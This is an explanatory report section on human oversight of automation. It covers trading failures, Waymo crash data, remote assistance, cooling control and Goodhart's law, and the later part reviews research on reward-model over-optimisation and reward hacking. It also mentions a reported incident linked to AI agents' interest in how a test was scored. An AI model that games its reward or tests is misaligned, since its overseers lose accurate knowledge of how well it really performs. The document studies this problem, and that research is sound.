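The exchange's software triggered the pause without human approval. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, the software checks for a cascade of automatic sell orders, in which each sale lowers the price and sets off the next. During the pause, traders can place new orders. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with starting the recovery. CME Group has an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash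 crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising, so the recovery can't have started because the algorithm stopped.

The pause was less effective outside the E-Mini. A second shortage of buyers, in individual shares, began at around 2:45. Even in the E-Mini, there were far fewer buy and sell orders waiting afterwards than before, according to FIA. The cause of the crash remains in dispute. The regulators' report did not attribute it to manipulation, but US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-Mini market that day.

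Delay helped here because it applied to every trader at once. The fall would probably have been worse if buyers alone had needed a manager's approval for each order. The fund company could also have prevented much of the trouble by using an algorithm that took account of price and time as well as volume, as it had for a sale of similar size within the previous year.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an error in its software. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the regulator's findings.

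Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that morning. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers that sent out orders but missed the eighth, which still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A signal in the new orders activated the old code. That code had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counting function elsewhere without testing the code that remained. So the eighth server kept sending orders to the market for shares that customers had already received.

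In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It made about 1,500 trades a second and lost roughly $10 million a minute. No one could have approved these trades one at a time. Knight had people on the loop, but they couldn't work out what was happening fast enough.

Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't set these up as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The monitoring screen raised no alarms, so it relied entirely on someone watching it. It also didn't show the account's $2 million limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. While the orders were still going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old code on those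 servers too, which made the problem worse.

As in the shower example, Knight's staff acted on late information while the error grew, but their information was also incomplete and they were unsure what their correction would do. It made the error worse. Knight had no automatic control to shut the system down and no written procedure for when staff should disconnect it. Knight eventually stopped the trading orders itself, though the SEC's order doesn't identify which step worked.

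Knight needed a different automatic check from the pause that took effect in the flash crash. That pause responded to a falling price in a single market, whereas Knight was buying some stocks and selling others while its staff struggled for 45 minutes. An automatic check could have compared the orders leaving Knight's system with the orders coming in, or blocked new orders once the firm had too much money at risk. The SEC criticised Knight for having neither.

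### When waiting costs little

A delay matters little if the situation hardly changes while people are deciding. The lender learns whether its model is choosing good borrowers only after about twelve months. If a committee took two weeks to approve each change to the model, the total delay would rise from 52 weeks to 54, and the fastest stable rate of correction would fall by less than 4 per cent. The lender can therefore accept slow approval for changes to its model, even though two weeks would be too long for a loan applicant who needs the money within days.

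Queues are also short when there are few cases. If two applications arrived each hour, the officer who can clear 12 an hour would answer each in six minutes on average, including five minutes of review. An organisation that rarely asks for approval can get a careful answer quickly, provided the reviewer isn't busy with other work.

If people can easily undo an action's consequences, nobody has to wait for approval, because a reviewer can check the action afterwards. Demirer and colleagues describe a commit as a reversible change to the code, so a mistake in one need not do much harm if somebody finds it soon. Knight, by contrast, could remove its code from a server within minutes but couldn't return the shares it had bought.

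Installing that code, by contrast, was well suited to human approval. A second technician could presumably have checked all eight servers in an afternoon, and Knight began the installation on 27 July, five days before the code had to work. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have prevented the incident.

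## Are fully automated vehicles and plants better than supervised ones?

A car at 30 miles an hour covers 44 feet every second, too fast for a person to approve each steering movement. A carmaker that automates driving can either keep a person at the wheel to watch and take over (a human "on the loop") or let the car drive with nobody watching. Both kinds of car are now in use alongside manually driven cars, so driving offers a rare chance to compare manual, supervised and fully automated operation. The comparison is rough because the cars and roads also differ.

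### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles. Waymo compares the number of crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published figures. The confidence intervals are based on those counts and treat the human rate as exact, so they are slightly too narrow.

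| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The newest peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers fewer miles, at 56.7 million. It found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, with a confidence interval from 39 to 99 per cent. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo. An earlier paper by the same group, on 7.1 million miles, found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. That estimate has barely changed while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold.

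Waymo's cars are much better at avoiding some types of crash than others. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, human drivers would have had 169 and Waymo had 88. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the human total. Presumably many of them are people driving into the back of a Waymo, which its software can't always prevent, though the Waymo may contribute by braking unexpectedly.

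*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars. It describes its results as consistent with the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but a comparison that doesn't account for mileage can't show which cars crash less often.

### How far the crash figures go

Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles. Its report, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. The analysis isn't fully independent, because the miles and crash reports came from Waymo.

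The researchers also had to use a lot of judgement. Companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on a driveway, so they reviewed 736 crashes from all the companies and decided that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of them. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Many people don't report crashes they should, which would make human drivers look safer than they are and understate Waymo's advantage.

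Crashes were 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, they were 4 per cent higher. Waymo claims a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco, but that figure measures a different outcome from the 35 per cent one. Waymo also weights the human crash rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, which raises that rate if those districts are dense and crash-prone.

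Waymo also raises the human injury rate, which favours its cars but is justified because police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The count of serious crashes could also rise, because Waymo classifies them from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

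The average human driver is a fairly weak benchmark, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, that also compared its cars with newer vehicles. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles overall, and 90 per cent fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of human-driven cars therefore explains little of the gap. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more informative, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

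All of this evidence is about Waymo on city streets with little snow. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, where it has driven few miles. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for the other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. However, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found mileage for Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, and estimated a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's. Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later closed the service. Looking only at companies that still run large fleets would give too favourable a picture of driverless cars.

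### Too few miles to count deaths

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles can't settle whether driverless cars prevent them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how many miles a test would need. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate *λ*, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*λn*). Setting this to 5 per cent gives

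*n* = ln(20) / *λ* ≈ 275 million miles.

Driving that distance without a death would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a fleet is no more deadly than human drivers. Waymo has driven almost that far, but in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo was not at fault, but the death still counts because the human rate also includes deaths in crashes where one of the drivers was blameless. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and each further death increases it.

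Showing that driverless cars are safer is harder than showing that they are no more dangerous. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet whose true death rate was 20 per cent lower would have to drive about 11 billion miles to demonstrate this reliably. At four million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in early 2026, that would take more than 50 years. If driverless cars cut deaths by 80 per cent, around 600 million miles would probably be enough. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to estimate deaths separately.

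### Help from a distance

Waymo's cars have no driver, but remote assistants help them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that these assistants don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. In a confusing situation, the software sends a question to an assistant, who replies with advice that the software can use or reject. The car is therefore fully automated for most decisions and gets human advice on a few.

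In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The median one-way message delay was 150 milliseconds from American centres and 250 from centres abroad. These delays matter little when a car has already stopped, and the assistant presumably takes much longer to think. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some American staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour, but Waymo says they have done this only in training.

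Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need help from remote assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that Waymo, Tesla and five other companies all refused to disclose this. If assistants answer a question every few miles, the low crash rate depends on them as well as the cars, and it might rise if the companies employed fewer assistants.

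Advice from a human assistant can also make a car's behaviour worse. The Senate report describes a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Every company had assured the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is a single case, but it looks like the reverse of automation bias, since the software accepted a person's answer when there was reason to reject it.

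### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Videos showed Waymos stopped in intersections. Waymo confirmed that the main cause was a delay in answering the cars' requests for confirmation. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes check with a human assistant before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog.

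Waymo testified at a city hearing that its cars coped well early in the blackout but had trouble in the evening as the requests mounted, The Voice of San Francisco reports. City officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the state regulator that its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

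A small team can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1,000 cars each send one request every five hours, and each request takes an assistant two minutes. On average this keeps fewer than seven assistants busy, so a team of 20 could answer nearly every request at once. If a power cut makes each car send three requests an hour, the fleet needs 100 assistants, and the 20 on duty would fall steadily further behind. Any company that plans its staffing from ordinary days has the same weakness, because a single event can make the whole fleet need help at the same time.

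The backlog can also make itself worse, because a stopped car blocks others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first. He speculated that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests had made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

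Waymo responded by reducing the need for human confirmation. It said it had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that it would now give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross intersections more decisively. This is a reasonable fix for dead traffic lights, but some other event could still make the whole fleet need help at once. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED.

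### Partial automation with a driver watching

Many new cars offer partial automation, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one in front while the driver watches. People are poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails, so this arrangement might bring little benefit, and the insurers' data are consistent with this.

IIHS (2024) describes two sets of results for Nissan and BMW cars, the first based on insurance claims. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, but Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, added no further benefit. BMW's system also added no statistically significant benefit.

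The second set, from police reports, looked better for Nissan at first. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) compared rates of front-to-rear crashes.

| Nissan Rogue equipped with | Front-to-rear crashes, compared with cars without these features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | −49% |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | −54% |
| ProPILOT Assist | −62% |

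If ProPILOT Assist had caused the extra reduction, the benefit should have been largest on fast roads, where drivers mostly use it. Cicchino found the same benefit on slow roads, where the system's lane-centring works only behind another vehicle. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and the cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights. In an earlier bulletin, HLDI, the insurers' data institute, had taken lower claims as early evidence that the system was preventing crashes, but a car's other equipment can easily make one feature look more effective than it is.

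The results don't show that partial automation is useless. Neither dataset records whether the system was on during a crash, the cars date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may be better. The results also can't show that Waymo's cars are safer because they have no supervising driver, since a Waymo also has far more sensors than a Rogue and a company maintains it. A fairer test would run the same cars on the same streets with and without a supervisor. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* comes closest to this test. It found that test cars with trained safety drivers crashed in San Francisco at about the same rate as human drivers. But companies use safety drivers mainly while the software is immature, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the supervisor from the quality of the software.

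### Taking control for a few seconds

Automatic emergency braking is better supported by evidence than partial automation, even though it does much less of the driving. It leaves the driver in charge until a crash is imminent, then brakes automatically. The driver doesn't have to supervise the system for long, dull periods, and the system doesn't depend on the driver responding quickly.

The US Air Force uses the same division of labour to stop F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. Pilots who are disoriented or have blacked out in a hard turn can't respond to a warning. In 2014 the Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares an escape manoeuvre with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to escape, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at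 about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot, usually within seconds.

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so they would switch off a system that intervened too early. Its designers therefore put avoiding harm first, not interfering with the mission second, and preventing collisions third. The computer waits until a pilot in control would almost certainly have acted already, and pilots can override it.

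By the early 2020s the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16 and helped to develop the system, credited it with saving more than ten aircraft and slightly more pilots, since some F-16s carry two people. Over Arizona in 2016, a student blacked out in a turn and dived towards the ground while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Counting a "save" means judging what would otherwise have happened. A pilot might occasionally have recovered unaided, but the system intervenes so late that there is little chance of that.

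### Cooling data centres

Data centres use a lot of electricity to cool their computers. The best settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers depend on the weather, the load and each other, so they are hard for a person to work out. Google automated the choice of settings in two stages.

In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a system that predicted energy use and recommended settings, which operators then put into effect. A data centre used up to 40 per cent less energy for cooling when the recommendations were on. This amounted to a 15 per cent cut in the site's total non-computing energy use, which includes electrical losses and other overheads. The test compared the same site with and without the recommendations, but DeepMind published only a short account and a graph of a typical day.

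Operators found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, so in the second stage the software controlled the equipment directly. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) says the system read thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy within the safety limits. It discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently. The software checked the remaining choices against limits the operators had set, and the local control system checked them again before acting. Operators could switch off AI control at any time and return the plant to its ordinary automatic rules.

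Under direct AI control, efficiency improved on the historical record by 12 per cent at launch and about 30 per cent after nine months. The 30 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with the 40 per cent figure for advice, because it measures energy per unit of cooling against past performance, while the 40 per cent figure compares results with the advice on and off. DeepMind also deliberately kept the automatic system within narrow limits. Direct control saved the operators effort, but the published figures can't show that it chose better settings than operators following the same advice would have.

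Later trials found smaller savings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a DeepMind system in two commercial buildings and reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre and saved 14 to 21 per cent without breaking any safety limit. Both trials compared the new software with conventional automatic controllers, so they show that a learned controller can beat a fixed one but give little evidence of how either compares with an attentive operator.

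### What the successes share

Each of these systems has a goal that instruments can measure. A meter records the energy a chiller uses, and a computer can calculate an aircraft's distance from a hillside. Engineers also learn of problems quickly. The cooling software gets new readings every five minutes, and a driverless fleet has sudden stops and minor scrapes every day, which can reveal faults long before anyone can count deaths. The lender waits a year to learn whether its model chose good borrowers, so the success of automatic cooling is weak evidence that automatic lending would work.

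Engineers also gave these systems hard limits that hold even when the software's predictions are wrong. Operators set the cooling limits, the F-16 system can make only one kind of manoeuvre, and Waymo restricts where its cars drive. Knight Capital's order software, by contrast, had a measurable task and fast feedback but no cap on its trading.

Automation also works better when the system has a safe state to return to. The cooling plant can go back to its old rules, and the F-16's computer can return control to the pilot once the aircraft is climbing. A car in the middle of an intersection has no such state, because stopping there is dangerous. Waymo's crash figures include collisions with its stationary cars, but not the delays to fire engines stuck behind them.

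## What goes wrong when a system optimises a measure instead of the goal?

The operators of a cooling plant can meter most of what they want from its software. Lenders, hospitals and schools usually can't measure their goals this directly, so they give their staff and software a proxy objective. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The better-known wording of Goodhart's law came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

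That wording does not specify how the measure fails or how much harm results. Both matter for human control, because people can notice some kinds of failure much more easily than others.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four forms of the law, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

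In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks a lot of noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better players on average, but the tallest candidate will rarely be the best one. If the goal and the noise are independent and follow bell curves, a candidate's expected lead in the goal is their lead in the measure multiplied by

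Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)).

When measurement error and true ability have equal variance, a candidate who scores 20 points above average is really about 10 points better than average. Every inexact measure has this problem, but the harm is mild because a candidate with a higher score is still more likely to be the better one.

The extremal form appears when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which people checked the measure. Wind gauges can read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. Someone who predicts storm damage from the readings could be right for years and then badly underestimate the damage from a hurricane.

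In the causal form, acting on the measure changes how it relates to the goal. A power company might use a model of wind speeds to choose a site and then cover it with windmills, which slow the wind enough to make the model wrong.

In the adversarial form, somebody else exploits the measure for their own goals. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India tried to reduce the number of cobras by offering a reward for dead ones, but people started breeding cobras to claim it and the number of live cobras rose.

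Pushing a measure too far can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often the measure is wildly wrong. Suppose a lender's model gives a perfect score to one hopeless applicant in 10,000. This would hardly affect a lender that approves half of all applicants, but one that approves only the top scorer in every 10,000 might lend only to hopeless applicants.

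### An objective that leaves something out

A measure can also be perfectly accurate and still omit something that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this case mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A list of *L* attributes, *s*₁ to *s*_L, describes the state of the world, and a person's utility *U(s)* rises with each one. Limited resources impose the constraint *C(s)* ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with each attribute, so once the resources are fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute *i* has a minimum value, *b*ᵢ.

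The person can change the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI system. The person gives the robot a proxy objective that rises with *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The robot then gradually changes the world to raise the proxy as high as the resources allow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. A simpler version needs only revenue, *r*, and well-being, *w*. The true value is *r* + *w*. Resources limit the two to *r*² + *w*² ≤ 100, and neither can fall below zero. The designers tell the software to maximise revenue because it is easy to measure and well-being is not.

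| Revenue (the proxy) | Well-being (omitted) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.80 | 9.60 | 12.40 |
| 6.00 | 8.00 | 14.00 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8.00 | 6.00 | 14.00 |
| 9.60 | 2.80 | 12.40 |
| 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

The software starts at the top row and works down. At first the trade is good, because revenue rises by 3.2 units while well-being falls by only 1.6. The last 0.4-unit rise in revenue comes with a 2.8-unit fall in well-being. A manager who watched only revenue would see steady improvement, although the site ends up worse than it began.

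The software reduces well-being because doing so frees resources for revenue, not because it is hostile to well-being. The paper's first theorem generalises this. If the robot's changes settle at some final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them a little and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so its changes would not have settled.

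The second theorem concerns how bad the result can be. In the example, the loss is limited because well-being stops at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the exact condition under which the loss has no limit, so that the person's utility ends up below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every utility level *u*, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least *u* is compact (closed and bounded). In plainer terms, going too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad. The theorem also assumes that utility, the resource limit and the proxy are continuous and strictly increasing in their attributes, and that the robot reaches the proxy's maximum.

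The condition fails if, for example, the website's resource limit is *r* + *w* ≤ 10, with no floor on either attribute. Each extra unit of revenue would then reduce well-being by exactly one unit. The total would stay at 10 however long the software ran, so ignoring well-being would do no harm. The theorem applies when trades get worse as they continue, either because people value each extra unit less or because gaining each extra unit means giving up more of something else. Most real trades probably get worse in this way.

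The result describes where optimisation eventually leads but doesn't predict when the harm begins. In the table, optimising for revenue improves the site until past the halfway point. A company that has weak software or stops early could gain a lot from an incomplete objective and never reach the point where the harm begins.

### Two remedies in theory

One remedy is to limit what the system may change. If it must keep constant every attribute the proxy omits, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Suppose the website starts out wasting resources, with revenue at 2.8 and well-being at 6. The system can raise revenue to 8 without changing well-being, which increases the true value from 8.8 to 14. In the table's starting position no resources are idle, so the same rule would block any increase in revenue. A larger difficulty is that designers must protect attributes they may never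 have listed. A later section covers the limits and audits that organisations use.

The other remedy is for the person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. The best proxy for the next interval uses the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources. For the website this is 1/(2*r*) for revenue and 1/(2*w*) for well-being. The designers should therefore target revenue while it is lower than well-being and stop when the two are equal, at 7.07.

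Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the proxy works under strong assumptions. The person must see the whole state, including the attributes that the proxy omits. The robot must not interfere with the updates, and it must be efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only to gain something on the proxy. If the robot might destroy well-being for almost no gain on the proxy, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately.

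The updates also have to be fast relative to the changes the robot makes. If the website's revenue rises by one unit a week, the true value peaks after about four weeks and is below its starting point after seven. With weekly reviews, a person could stop the software close to the peak, but by the time of a quarterly review, well-being would be at zero. Wiener's warning about speed applies here too, except that the person is now correcting the objective instead of a single action.

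Using both remedies together eventually leads to the best feasible state, but only if all of their assumptions hold at once. Another approach, covered in the next section, is to make the system uncertain about the goal so that it defers to a person.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Companies that train language models face this problem because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A common method is to show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train a second model to predict their choices. The score from this "reward model" then serves as the proxy objective.

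Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can push such a score before it misleads them. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with its preferences and trained much smaller reward models on most of these labels. At every stage they could then compare the score they were optimising with the large model's "true" score.

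The simplest kind of optimisation they studied is best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger *n* means stronger optimisation. They measured how far this moves the results from the starting model using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

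Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true reward, counted from zero at the start, closely followed

*R(d)* = *d*(*a* − *bd*).

The number *a* sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and *b* sets how quickly the reward model's errors outweigh that improvement. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the slope of the true reward is 1 − 0.2*d*, so the reward peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5. It falls back to zero at *d* = 10, where the answers are no better than the starting model's, and beyond that point they are worse.

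These values of *a* and *b* only illustrate the shape. Reaching *d* = 5 would take around 200 billion answers to each question, while Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, or a *d* of about 3.2. With the coefficients in their experiments, the true reward also rose and then fell. They chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself instead of selecting among its answers, gave a similar rise and fall, with *R(d)* = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*). Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline milder. The language model's size made little difference to how much it over-optimised, although the researchers tried only two sizes. They also tested one way of limiting change, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It worked like stopping early and did not improve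 the true reward at any given distance.

Gao and colleagues think the eventual decline is mostly due to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. If, for example, longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model would keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even when they were much longer than anybody wants to read.

### What newer work has changed

The same problem occurs when developers train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model checks, or with automatic verifiers, which mark answers right or wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that one model's true score on an unfamiliar set of medical questions rose to 31.2 per cent at around training step 240. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28 per cent, while the proxy score had climbed to 72. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. The survey *Reward Hacking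 in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that a method that trains on people's preferences without a separate reward model degrades in a similar way.

Not every flaw in a measure does damage, and one type tested in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) was harmless. The paper used deliberately flawed verifiers to train a model to explain its decisions, in a setting where the true reward could be calculated exactly. With one verifier, the proxy finished at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Another verifier gave nearly every answer full marks almost immediately, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps.

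*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as a system optimises a proxy harder, the true reward can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and rise later. When it rises and then falls, developers should stop at the peak, but they can't find the peak without at least some measurements of the true reward.

Better selection methods can prevent some of the decline. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-*n* goes wrong when *n* is large. It also describes a more pessimistic method, which allows for the reward model's uncertainty and doesn't get worse with more computation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that pessimistic selection beats best-of-*n*. Evidence on limiting change is more encouraging than in 2022, since *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites later research in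 which such limits reduced the problem. These methods help with errors in estimating a measure, but they can't restore something the measure leaves out, such as the website's well-being.

Researchers have also tested whether repeatedly updating the reward model reduces over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add *bd* ln *k* to the true reward. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), retraining reduced over-optimisation, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some over-optimisation always remained.

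All of these results come from models that find flaws in a measure by chance during training. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the measure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) linked a hacking incident that year to AI agents' interest in how a test was scored.

### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

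The best-documented case of a bad proxy in wide use comes from American health care. Health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so many health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, this kind of software covers about 200 million people a year.

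*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such tool with data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The tool used each patient's insurance claims to predict the cost of their care the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient was above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

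The tool did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the tool underestimated how ill Black patients were, because spending on them was $1,801 a year lower than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers suggest several causes for the lower spending, including poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor, and worse relationships between Black patients and the doctors who treat them.

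The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. Yet all the models looked reasonably accurate by ordinary standards. The highest-risk group chosen by the cost model accounted for 16.5 per cent of all spending and 10.5 per cent of active chronic conditions, compared with 12.1 and 14.8 per cent for the group chosen by the illness model. A developer comparing these figures could easily have concluded that the choice of outcome hardly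 mattered.

### What the doctors corrected

Doctors were in the loop for most enrolments, because they reviewed patients above the 55th percentile. They received information from each patient's health records and insurance data, which gave them much more than predicted spending. The programme enrolled 1.3 per cent of the sample. The table compares those patients with the ones that four simulated rules would have selected.

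| How the programme fills its places | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, with doctors involved | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted illness overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

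The doctors' choices raised the Black share by 0.9 percentage points over a random draw, which could be due to chance. Choosing the sickest patients with similar scores would have raised it by 8.6 points. On these two measures, a fully automatic rule with a better objective would have far outperformed doctors working from the tool's scores.

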